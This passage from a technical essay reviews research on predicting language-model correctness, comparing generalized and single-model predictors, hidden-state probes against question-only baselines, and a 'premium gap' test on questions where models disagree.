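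An experiment on batch size suggests that Llama isn't a special case. Smaller batches mean more updates from the same data. An SCM predicting Qwen2.5-7B reached 79.2% accuracy with batches of 16 and 80.3% with batches of 2, which gave it as many updates as the GCM. The GCM's accuracy for this model was 81.6%, so the extra updates closed almost half of the gap without data from other models. They also raised the ECE from 0.025 to 0.118, which is why the researchers chose batches of 16.

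Longer training might also shrink the GCM's lead in the versions with less information. Its lead of 0.046 with the question alone, for example, comes from a single pass through the data.

### Eight labels for every question

What remains after longer training, a lead of 0.018 for Llama, must have something to do with the additional answers. The simplest explanation is statistical. Suppose 70% of comparable models would answer a certain question correctly. An SCM gets one label for it, 1 or 0, and both are far from 0.7. The standard deviation of the average of n independent labels is

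√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true success rate. With p = 0.7, this is 0.46 for one label and 0.16 for eight.

The GCM can approximate such an average without computing it explicitly. It is trained on each question eight times, each time with a different model's name and response. To the extent that it learns from the question itself, training moves its output towards the share of those answers that are correct. Kadavath and colleagues used the same effect when they trained P(IK) on 30 answers per question, but all 30 came from one model.

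The calculation overstates the benefit for several reasons. An SCM can also average, over similar questions, so it has far more than one label to learn from on any common topic. And the eight labels aren't independent. Models that learned from much the same text will sometimes fail together on questions that other models of their ability would get right. If the labels for a question have a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard deviation becomes

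√(p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

With ρ = 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, eight labels give 0.29, about as good as two or three independent ones.

Averaging labels also adds little on the many questions that models all get right or all get wrong. In *AutoformBench* (2026), nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, attempted 341 tasks in formalizing advanced mathematics, which means writing it in a language that a computer can check. All nine solved 129 of the tasks and no model solved another 59, so extra labels could add information only on the remaining 153.

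### More answers or more models

Whether eight answers from the same model would do as well as one answer from each of eight models depends on how much a model's success varies between attempts at the same question. Repeating a question gives a better estimate of the model's chance of success when that success is largely a matter of luck, but adds little when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

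Evidence from *Switchcraft* (2026), a router for requests that involve calling software tools, favors the second possibility. Its developers ran each model 20 times on every request and trained on the success rates instead of single results. This made no dramatic difference, because most rates were close to 0 or 1.

A single label is often an accurate record of what one model can do, but it is a noisy signal for an SCM because it doesn't show why the model failed. Llama may fail a question because the question is hard, which is useful to know for similar questions, or because it never learned one particular fact, which may have no bearing on any other question. If seven other models answered correctly, the failure is probably specific to Llama.

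Including models of different ability also helps show how hard a question is. In 30 of the 36 possible pairs of models in *AutoformBench*, the model with the higher total solved at least 95% of what the other model solved. When results are nested like this, a question that a strong model solves and a weak one fails has a difficulty between their abilities. Further answers from the strong model alone would show only that it can solve the question. The GCM's pool is well suited to estimating difficulty this way because its models range from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

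There is fairly good evidence that training on a variety of models helps predictors transfer to new ones. Hayes and colleagues trained predictors on the responses of one model and got an average AUROC between 0.672 and 0.759 on two others, while a predictor trained on all three reached 0.878. They caution that the pooled predictor had both more responses and more varied ones. It was also tested on models whose responses it had trained on. In a cleaner comparison, using only tests on unseen models, training on one model gave an AUROC of 0.71 on average, and training on two gave 0.843.

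More training responses are unlikely to explain that jump. In a separate test of training-set size, 2,000 responses gave 91% of the full AUROC and 5,000 gave 96%. Unless the single-model runs were very small, doubling the data should have raised AUROC by only a few hundredths.

Another of their experiments supports this. A predictor trained on four strong models had a mean AUROC of only 0.649 on eleven unseen models. Adding the weaker GPT-5-mini to the training data raised the mean to 0.778. Judging by the composition of the final training set, GPT-5-mini added about 4,600 responses to some 19,500 from the four strong models. The gain was large for an increase of less than a quarter in training data, presumably because many of the unseen models were also weaker and made mistakes that the strong models don't make.

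*SIFT* (2026) comes closest to varying the diversity of the training models while keeping their number fixed, though its task is to judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. The AUROC on new models was 0.58 after training on one model, 0.60 with two models from the same family, 0.62 with two from different families and 0.65 with four models. If every model supplied the same amount of data, the small gain from 0.60 to 0.62 is due to diversity alone.

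These results don't settle why the GCM beats an SCM. An SCM has an easier task than transfer because it predicts the same model it was trained on, and adding other models' answers can hurt as well as help. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) trained small text classifiers either on one model's answers or on those of a whole group, using 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The pooled classifier didn't always predict better, even though it received all the group's answers to a question together and could tell when the models disagreed.

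Xia and colleagues counted how often each method did best across models, datasets, prompts and measures. With the usual training loss, cross-entropy, the pooled classifier did best most often. With focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right, the classifier trained on a single model did best more often, and it was the best method overall. These counts ignore the size of each win, so they don't show that pooling does harm, but they suggest that a better way of training on one model's answers can provide part of the same benefit. Zhou and colleagues likewise found almost no gain when they pooled the results of 15 models to train an assessor on demand ratings, although an assessor with only 19 numbers to learn from may need less data.

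A comparison at the same total number of labels is missing. Xiao and colleagues already have the data for a small version, in which a predictor would be trained on 1,250 examples from each of the eight histories, all on different questions. It would train on these 10,000 examples for as long as an SCM trains on 10,000 from one model. Both predictors would have one label per question, and only the number of models the labels came from would differ. If the mixed predictor did as well as the SCM or better, models would be largely interchangeable as sources of labels, and the GCM's remaining lead would seem to come from having more labels.

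Matching the GCM's 80,000 labels with answers from a single model is harder, because the MMLU set has only about 14,000 questions. It would take either many more questions or eight answers to each one. If *Switchcraft* is a guide, the repeated answers would mostly agree, so new questions would make the better test.

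## How much of a probe's success comes from the question

A generalized correctness model does better mostly because it estimates more accurately which questions are hard, and it can do this without access to the target model's internals. A probe has that access but may still rely on information available from the question alone. After a model processes a question, its hidden states contain the question's topic, its format and many other features that any reader could identify. If these features predict errors, a probe can score well without any information about whether the model has learned the answer.

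Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, try to measure how much features of the question contribute to a probe's success. They study probes that predict before the model answers, so the probes can't use the wording of the answer.

### Three shortcuts

Some shortcuts come from incomplete answer keys. In ParaRel, a collection of factual prompts, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so the correct answer "mathematics" is marked wrong. Many questions about a person's field have this problem, and a probe can learn to predict an error for any question of this type.

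Topics also differ in how often a model gets them wrong. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe that only detects history questions will have an AUROC above 0.5. But it will predict failure on a question about Abraham Lincoln even if Lincoln is the one historical figure the model has learned about.

Question format matters because some formats make the answer easier to guess. On Mintaka, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 8B answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those that asked for a number.

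"Shortcut" is slightly harsh when it comes to topics. A model's weakness in history is a real part of its δ and worth predicting, though graded answers alone are enough to detect it.

### The approximate question-side effect

It is hard to find every shortcut by hand, so Seo and colleagues estimate their total effect. The target model answers a set of questions, and the researchers grade the answers. They then run each question through Sentence-BERT, a program with 22.7 million parameters that turns a text into an embedding. Sentence-BERT can represent topic and format, but it is too small to hold much of the target model's factual knowledge. A classifier learns to predict from these embeddings whether the target model was right, and its AUROC on new questions is the approximate question-side effect, or AQE. (There is also a version for accuracy.) The researchers train a classifier of the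 same design on the target model's hidden states and take the difference:

contribution of the model's own state ≈ AUROC of the probe − AQE.

The AQE is thus the AUROC of a specific assessor, here used as a control for a probe.

For Llama 3 8B, the AQE was between 0.667 and 0.826 on all six datasets they tried. On four of them, they also trained probes and made a second version with fewer shortcuts, either by dropping the question types that are easy or hard to guess or by testing on topics that were absent from training:

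| Dataset and version | Probe | AQE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.806 | 0.701 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or number questions, new topics | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
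| Explain, original | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

(The paper prints two AQE values for HotpotQA. The other, 0.684, is also its value for a different dataset and is probably a copying error. The difference for the original Mintaka follows from the two AUROCs, though the paper prints 0.085.)

The AQE accounts for 84% of the probe's AUROC above 0.5, the level of guessing, on the original ParaRel dataset and for 56% to 66% on the other three original datasets. On versions with fewer shortcuts, its share fell to 37% for ParaRel and 23% for HotpotQA, but the probes also performed much worse. Results were similar for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on ParaRel, where the probe's AUROC fell from 0.899 to 0.687 on new topics.

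On the three datasets with short answers, the difference grew when the shortcuts were removed. Seo and colleagues infer that probes rely more on the model's own state when the question helps less. Overlap between the information in the question and in the model's state could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model is unsure about most history questions and its hidden states reflect this. The topic predicts the same errors, so the subtraction attributes the probe's success in predicting them entirely to the question. On Explain, where the model must describe a person, place or work, the difference shrank by more than half.

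There is also an error in the opposite direction, because anything about a question that Sentence-BERT doesn't capture counts as the model's own state, even if another reader would have noticed it. I would not treat the difference as a firm upper or lower bound on self-knowledge.

### Confidence in a single word

Seo and colleagues propose SCAO ("semantic compression by answering in one word") to draw more on the model's own state. They tell the model to answer in one word and average the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. Without this instruction, a model often starts by repeating the subject of the question, which takes no knowledge and gets a high probability. When the researchers asked Llama 3 8B to explain *Breaking Dawn*, it tended to start with the title. With the instruction, its top candidate was "Tw", the start of "Twilight", the name of the book's series.

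These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| Dataset and version | Ordinary confidence | One-word confidence | Probe | Probe with one-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.710 | 0.692 | 0.888 | 0.890 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.595 | 0.731 | 0.703 | 0.761 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Mintaka, both changes | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.749 |
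| Explain, new topics | 0.506 | 0.623 | 0.686 | 0.700 |

One-word confidence is a single number, but on the three short-answer datasets with fewer shortcuts it did slightly better than a probe that takes thousands of numbers as input. It did much worse than the probe on the original ParaRel, presumably because it can't use the topic to predict correctness. It also did worse on Explain, where one word is weak evidence of whether a long description will be accurate.

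The researchers don't compute an AQE for confidence, assuming that a single number can hold little information about the question. But shared difficulty is also a single number, and it made Llama 2's confidence useful for predicting GPT-4's errors. The results show that one-word confidence predicts correctness well on new topics, but they don't establish how much of that success is specific to the model.

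### A direction that transfers

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, draw a more favorable conclusion about probes. They record a model's hidden state h at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. They average these states over the questions that the model goes on to answer correctly, which gives μ_right, and over the rest, which gives μ_wrong. The difference between the averages is a direction, and a question's score is its position along it:

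w = μ_right − μ_wrong, score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. This is about the simplest probe there is. The researchers chose it to test whether correctness corresponds to a single direction in the hidden states, and it needs little data. With 2,560 graded trivia questions, it did as well as with the full 48,540.

The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. They derived the direction from TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. Three ask for the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities are in, and the winners of Olympic gold medals. The other two are simple sums and GSM8K, which contains mathematical word problems.

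For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. They also trained assessors on OpenAI's embeddings of the trivia questions and the same graded answers, using either logistic regression or XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs in the paper are:

| Test questions | Direction | Assessor, logistic regression | Assessor, XGBoost | Stated confidence |
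|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.776 | 0.807 | 0.862 | 0.572 |
| Notable people | 0.749 | 0.657 | 0.568 | 0.577 |
| Cities | 0.842 | 0.683 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Medals | 0.665 | 0.613 | 0.554 | 0.553 |
| Simple sums | 0.834 | 0.444 | 0.449 | 0.612 |
| GSM8K | 0.557 | 0.575 | 0.544 | 0.543 |

On new kinds of factual questions, the direction was clearly better than the assessors, though its lead was narrower on Medals, where the logistic assessor beat it for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence also beat the direction on simple sums, at 0.913 against 0.835.

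The direction did not transfer to GSM8K, where its AUROC ranged from 0.499 to 0.601. Success on a problem with several steps may depend on computation that happens after the question ends. The models also solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, which suggests that they answered without writing out their working. The hidden states contain some usable signal, since directions trained on GSM8K classified more of its answers correctly than the trivia directions did. Lugoloobi and colleagues likewise trained probes directly on mathematics problems and got AUROCs above 0.7 for several models.

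### What the outside baseline decides

The two sets of results are largely consistent. In both, an outside predictor given only an embedding of the question does well on familiar kinds of questions, and the hidden states are more useful on unfamiliar ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence that is absent from the question's surface meaning. That would follow only if the embedding captured everything an outside predictor could learn from the question.

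The direction's better transfer probably doesn't show that it carries more than public information. Among Mistral 7B's right answers about birth years, the answers for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, while those for the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith had two of the lowest. Anyone could guess that a model is more likely to know Einstein's birth year than Keith's. If the hidden states represent fame more directly than the embedding does, the direction will transfer better while still carrying only public information.

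Poor transfer from embeddings is weak evidence, since Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings transferred far better than word embeddings without using hidden states. Good transfer doesn't prove much either, because Villuri and colleagues found that rough rules for grading answers can create a probe signal that survives transfer tests.

The comparison also depends on which classifier is trained on the embeddings. On TriviaQA, the direction for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.759 for the logistic assessor and 0.853 for XGBoost. Both assessors used the same embeddings and graded answers. XGBoost beat the direction for all six models on TriviaQA, but the main comparison in *No Answer Needed* includes only the logistic assessor, which transfers better. A more flexible classifier on the hidden states might have beaten XGBoost on the embeddings.

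Many studies use much weaker baselines. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with the length of the question and with TF-IDF, a weighted count of its words. On mathematics, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.64 for word counts. On programming problems, word counts did almost as well as the probe for one model (0.86 against 0.91) and slightly better for a distilled DeepSeek model. The probes also predicted how hard human students had found a mathematics problem (with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model itself solved it (0.40 to 0.64). Human difficulty is a property of the question, so hidden states clearly hold a lot of public information about difficulty. The lower correlations for the models' own success rates may partly reflect noise, since the researchers estimated those rates from 5 or 50 attempts per problem.

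*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used a somewhat stricter test, comparing each probe with the best of four baselines. The baselines used the question's words, simple measurements of its text, its subject area and a human label for how obscure it was. For Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions, the hidden states added only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B they added 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA, two to six times as much as for Qwen on the same datasets. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because moving to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen changed the margin by less than two points. Llama's hidden states may hold more information about its own knowledge, or they may just represent public features such as fame more clearly. Baselines built on words and labels can't distinguish between these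 explanations.

Another language model's hidden states for the same question are a stronger outside baseline. When Ashuach and colleagues used this baseline, along with an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, the advantage of a model's own hidden states largely disappeared on complete test sets.

An earlier paper, *FacLens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), trained one probe on the hidden states of four models. The probe did about as well on each model as a probe trained on that model alone. This hints at a shared signal, as we would expect if the probes mostly use public features. But hidden states from different models are easy to tell apart, so the pooled probe could also have learned a separate rule for each model.

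The same problem arises for probes that work on answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) point out in *PARALLAX* that some popular benchmarks put a correct and a made-up answer in the same prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple measure of word overlap reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using any model internals. The 0.99 that *The Confidence Manifold* reports for probes trained on HaluEval is therefore poor evidence that hidden states represent truth. When models wrote their own answers, two kinds of trained probe worked well on HaluBench, one with an average AUROC of 0.879 over twelve models, but all 22 detection methods performed close to chance on RAGTruth.

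Comparing answers to the same question is one way to avoid having to choose a baseline. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, sampled several answers to each logic question from a 2.6-billion-parameter model and trained a probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. Across different questions, simple features of the question together with the model's token probabilities predicted success about as well as the probe. But given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time, a difference that cannot come from the question. This signal was also available from the text, since a separate language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens did about as well.

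## Testing predictors on questions where models disagree

Comparing two models on the same question is another way to control for the question. If only one answers correctly, the difficulty they share can't explain why the other failed. Kadavath and colleagues used such questions in a side experiment in 2022. Ashuach and colleagues made them the main test in work they posted in April 2026 and published that July at ACL, a conference on language processing.

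Ashuach and colleagues, like Xiao and colleagues, found no clear advantage for self-prediction on complete test sets. They attribute this to how often models agree. If two models are right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions, a probe on an outside model can do well just by predicting whether that outside model would succeed. Equal scores therefore don't show that the target's hidden states contain no extra information. A test for extra information has to use the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, which Ashuach and colleagues call the disagreement subset.

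### A predictor with no information about its target

Take two models, A and B, that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and agree on 80 of them:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 60 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 |

Suppose a predictor has B's result on every question but no information about A. It predicts that A will get the same questions right as B, and it is correct 80% of the time. Pairing each of A's 70 right answers with each of its 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs for computing the AUROC. In 1,200 of them, B is also right on the first question and wrong on the second, so the predictor orders them correctly. It orders 100 pairs incorrectly. In the other 800, B has the same result on both questions, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (1,200 + 400) / 2,100, or 0.76.

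This predictor is wrong on all 20 questions where the models disagree, and its AUROC on them is 0, even though its overall score would be respectable for a probe.

A full test set can easily hide an advantage, because by the same count only 100 of the 2,100 pairs, less than 5%, compare two questions from the disagreement subset. If A's own probe has an AUROC 0.03 higher than an outside probe's on those pairs, the AUROC over all questions rises by about 0.001. A private signal could also help with some of the pairs that mix the two kinds of question, but the total gain would still be easy to miss. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) similarly reports that the link between confidence and performance comes mostly from items that every model gets right or every model gets wrong.

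Some agreement is just a result of accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure called error consistency that corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For A and B, chance agreement is 58%, so k = (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions by chance, so 80% agreement between them would be slightly below chance. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, using a refined measure that distinguishes between different wrong answers. If that trend has continued, the agreement problem is worse for today's frontier models than for the small ones in these experiments.

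### The premium gap

The three main models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Ashuach and colleagues later added Qwen3-32B. The factual questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka. The math questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM1K, a set of about a thousand grade-school word problems. Each model answered every question once, always choosing its most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

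For each target model, the researchers trained one linear probe on the target's hidden states and others on the outside models' hidden states for the same question. All of these probes learned from the target's graded answers, so the comparison varies only the hidden states, as a test of privileged access should.

The probes trained on all kinds of questions, including those on which the models agreed. The researchers split each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine and predicted the tenth, until every question had a prediction from a probe that had not trained on it. Only then did they select the questions on which two models disagreed. The result is the premium gap:

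premium gap = AUC of the target's own probe − AUC of the best outside probe.

AUC here means AUROC. Using the best of several outside probes makes the test a little strict, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high by chance.

On the full factual test sets, the gaps averaged over layers ranged from −0.014 to +0.021. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that no model has a reliable gap on these sets, although Gemma's three gaps were all positive and statistically significant. These gaps may have little to do with self-knowledge, since Gemma's hidden states were also often the best outside source for predicting whether the other models' answers were correct. Averaged over the four target models, the gap on each factual dataset was within about 0.001 of zero.

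On the disagreement subset, most of the factual gaps are positive. These are the averages over layers, with the gap at the best layer in brackets:

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 (0.056) | 0.034 (0.081) | 0.025 (0.035) | −0.010 (0.005) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 (0.065) | 0.018 (0.030) | 0.020 (0.042) | −0.011 (−0.007) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 (0.033) | 0.015 (0.039) | 0.015 (0.031) | −0.004 (0.011) |
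| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 (0.005) | 0.022 (0.012) | 0.015 (0.045) | −0.009 (0.001) |

Nine of the twelve factual averages are statistically significant, and the other three are all on Mintaka, the smallest factual dataset. Probes with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules than linear probes, gave a significant gap for all three main models on every factual dataset.

Qwen3-32B fits the pattern less well. It has no gap on Mintaka, and on TriviaQA its gap is smaller at the best layer than on average. The paper describes that best-layer gap as significant in the text but doesn't mark it as significant in the results table. The two Qwens also have the smallest average gaps on factual questions, at 0.012 and 0.015, against 0.027 for Gemma and 0.023 for Llama. This could be because each Qwen has the other as an outside model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that models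 from the same developer make more similar errors, and an outside model that makes some of the same errors as the target should be a better stand-in for it. This explanation is only a guess, since there are just four models to compare.

The factual gap is near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, becomes reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, and keeps growing towards the later layers. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the early layers hold mostly public features of the question, while later ones reflect what the particular model retrieves from memory.

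### Why mathematics looks different

There is no consistent gap on MATH at any depth. A shortage of data is not the reason, since each pair of the main models disagreed on 2,519 to 2,967 of the 10,000 MATH problems, more than on any of the factual datasets.

I put little weight on the GSM1K results in either direction. Qwen3-32B had a gap of +0.015. At the best layer, the gaps were −0.145 for Gemma, −0.090 for Llama and −0.096 for Qwen2.5-7B. If taken at face value, these negative gaps mean that outside models were much better predictors than the target itself. But each pair of these three models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. With so few problems, a single AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05, and choosing the best outside model and the best layer favors lucky results.

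Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can recognize, while success on factual questions depends on what each model happens to have learned. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in how much the model writes after the probe reads its hidden states. Factual answers were at most 32 tokens long, while the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working in mathematics. One model may make a mistake partway through its working that others don't, with no sign of it in that model's hidden states at the end of the question.

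Results from Lugoloobi and colleagues are consistent with that alternative. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose, but the AUROC of a probe reading its hidden states before it answered fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The correlation between the difficulty a probe predicted for GPT-OSS and human difficulty also fell, from about 0.65 to 0.45, as the model reasoned more. They call this signal model-specific, but they compared it with human difficulty and didn't test whether another language model's hidden states would have predicted it equally well.

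### What the gap can prove

The Rasch model shows why disagreements are a good place to look. If A has ability θ_A, B has ability θ_B, and exactly one of them answers a question correctly, the probability that it is A is

P(A right | one right) = σ(θ_A − θ_B).

The question's difficulty b has dropped out. It lowers the odds of success by the same factor for both models, so it has no bearing on which of them succeeded. A probe that has learned only shared difficulty will therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 on the disagreement subset, whichever model's hidden states it uses. Adding the terms for each model's particular strengths gives

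P(A right | one right) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + δ_Aq − δ_Bq).

The last term distorts the premium gap. When the models disagree on a question where B is unusually strong, B tends to be right and A wrong. A probe on B's hidden states has learned from the full set of questions that signs of B's success predict A's success. On the disagreement subset, those signs predict A's failure. The probe has had no chance to learn this reversal, so its AUROC can fall below 0.5.

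Part of the premium gap may therefore arise because the outside probe scores worse, not because the target's own probe scores better. For example, if A's probe captures only shared difficulty and has an AUROC of 0.50, while B's probe is lowered to 0.47, the premium gap is 0.03 even though A's hidden states reveal nothing specific to A.

Even then, a positive gap is evidence that hidden states carry information tied to a particular model. B's probe can suffer this penalty only if B's hidden states contain information about B's own strengths, and A's probe avoids it only if A's hidden states contain less information about B's strengths. The gap doesn't establish which of the two models has model-specific information. But every model in the experiment served as both target and outsider, and nearly all the factual gaps were positive, so the evidence is stronger for model-specific information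 in general than for any one model having it.

How large is the penalty likely to be? Ashuach and colleagues also express each gap as a percentage of the distance between the best outside probe's AUC and 1, and the approximate AUCs follow from that. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance, so the distance is 0.50:

| Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA | Best outside probe | Gemma's own probe |
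|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Disagreement subset | 0.50 | 0.53 |

By the same calculation, the best outside probes for the factual disagreements had AUCs between about 0.46 and 0.56, averaged over layers. If they had mainly been predicting the outside model's success, they would have done far worse, as the predictor in the worked example did. In that example, a probe whose score depends only on B's success, and which predicts B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, would reach only 0.63 on A over the full test set. Real outside probes roughly matched the target's own on the full test sets, so they must have relied mostly on signals that predict both models' results directly, most likely the difficulty of a question for both models.

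This makes a large penalty unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one, which would matter because the gap is about 0.02. Outside probes also train on the target's graded answers, so they can learn which topics the target is weak in. Without a penalty, they might have been somewhat above 0.5.

The recovered figures also show that the target's own signal is weak. Its AUC on factual disagreements was between about 0.49 and 0.57 averaged over layers, and at most about 0.61 at the best layer. When Gemma's own probe scores one question that only Gemma can answer and one that only the other model can, it gives the first a higher score little more than half the time.

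On MATH, both kinds of probe had an AUC, averaged over layers, of around 0.4 for Llama and around two thirds for Gemma. An AUC of 0.4 means that even Llama's own probe tended to give higher scores to the questions Llama got wrong. Difficulty may not cancel out on MATH as neatly as it does under the Rasch model, which makes the absence of a gap between the two kinds of probe harder to interpret.

Ashuach and colleagues answer a different objection, that a model's own probe could have an advantage on questions where models disagree without any privileged access. Disagreements tend to occur near the limit of what the models can do, and hidden states might differ there in a way that favors the model's own probe. They reply that such a shift should hurt both kinds of probe to a similar degree, but that outside probes get much worse while the target's own probes keep a consistent advantage.

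The advantage is real, but both kinds of probe get worse by similar amounts. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the outside probe loses about 0.23 and Gemma's own probe loses about 0.22. The significance tests make it unlikely that such small differences are all luck, but they can't separate a private signal from the penalty, because the penalty also puts only the outside probes at a disadvantage.

A third model, C, would help because selecting questions where A and B disagree doesn't indicate whether C was right. Signs of C's success therefore aren't systematically misleading, provided C resembles A and B about equally. The three main models would be enough to test, for example, whether Llama's own probe predicts Llama's results better than Gemma's probe does on questions where Llama and Qwen disagree. Training the probes on disagreements alone would be a poor substitute, because a probe on B could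 learn that signs of B's success mean failure for A. It might then match A's own probe even if both models had private information about themselves.

### Recalling something and being right

Even if a model's hidden states contain private information about factual questions, that information helps little. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation: hidden states mainly show whether the model is drawing on something it has learned, and it can do so and still be wrong.

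Llama 3 8B completed 12,293 prompts that each called for a fact, and got 3,506 right. The researchers then sorted the errors by how much each depended on the subject of the prompt. They blocked the model's later computation from using the subject's name and recorded how far its probabilities for the next word moved. An error counted as associated if the probabilities moved more than they did for the average right answer, and as unassociated otherwise. For example, a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a strong association that gives the wrong answer, while one that says the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is probably guessing.

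| How well each signal separates Llama's right answers from its errors (AUROC) | Unassociated errors (7,381) | Associated errors (1,406) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The way the errors were sorted partly explains the contrast. Associated errors are by definition those that depend on the subject more than a typical right answer does, so their resemblance to right answers is unsurprising. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the measurements that involve attention, the mechanism they blocked. But when they disturbed the hidden states directly, at the subject's name and at the end of the prompt, right answers and associated errors again responded alike.

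Page views are public, and they detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe does. So on factual questions, much of the information in hidden states is probably about how famous the subject is. Ashuach and colleagues found support for this when they reduced each question to its names and nouns. Probes on the target's hidden states kept 54% to 75% of the amount by which their AUC exceeded 0.5 on the three factual datasets. The remaining private signal is whether the target has learned about a subject of a given fame. This is hard to predict from another model, which would explain why the premium gap is small, confined to facts, and found in the layers where models retrieve them.

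Associated errors may also explain why the target's own probe is so weak on disagreements. They are most common for popular subjects, making up 14% of Llama's completions in the most popular group and 1% in the least popular. The 14% works out to nearly three in ten of its errors about popular subjects. When one model makes such an error and another has learned the right fact, the question enters the disagreement subset, and the first model's hidden states closely resemble those for a right answer.

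*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) applies the logic of disagreement within a single model. Four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and named actors in films, then judged whether each answer was correct. Lu derived a direction from right and wrong answers in one subject, much as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did, but used hidden states from the end of the answer. Lu then used the direction to score answers in the other subject, and tested it on conflicts, where the model confidently rejected a right answer or confidently endorsed a wrong one.

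Although the direction was derived from correctness alone, in all eight tests it ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers the model had rejected. These conflicts are a selected group, so the result doesn't show how often the direction follows the model's assessment over correctness in ordinary use. It does suggest that a probe that transfers to new questions may be detecting the model's assessment of its own answer. That assessment is information about the target, and it predicts correctness only as well as the model can judge its answers.

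An outside model is more likely to do well when it is given the answer. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained detectors to find the word where a made-up passage begins. They report that a detector using another model's hidden states can match or beat one using those of the model that wrote the text, even when the other model is smaller. This is consistent with the premium gap, which comes from probes given only the question. But Gupta and Buscaldi didn't separate the cases where the two models differ in knowledge.

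Even a clean premium gap would not establish introspection in the strong sense. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also represent its own states as states. A language model uses its hidden states in every task. A classifier can read a review's sentiment from them, but nobody concludes that the model is introspecting about sentiment. In the disagreement experiments, too, the researchers' probe reads the hidden states, and the model is never asked how likely it is to be right.

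## What the stated confidence of twenty models has in common

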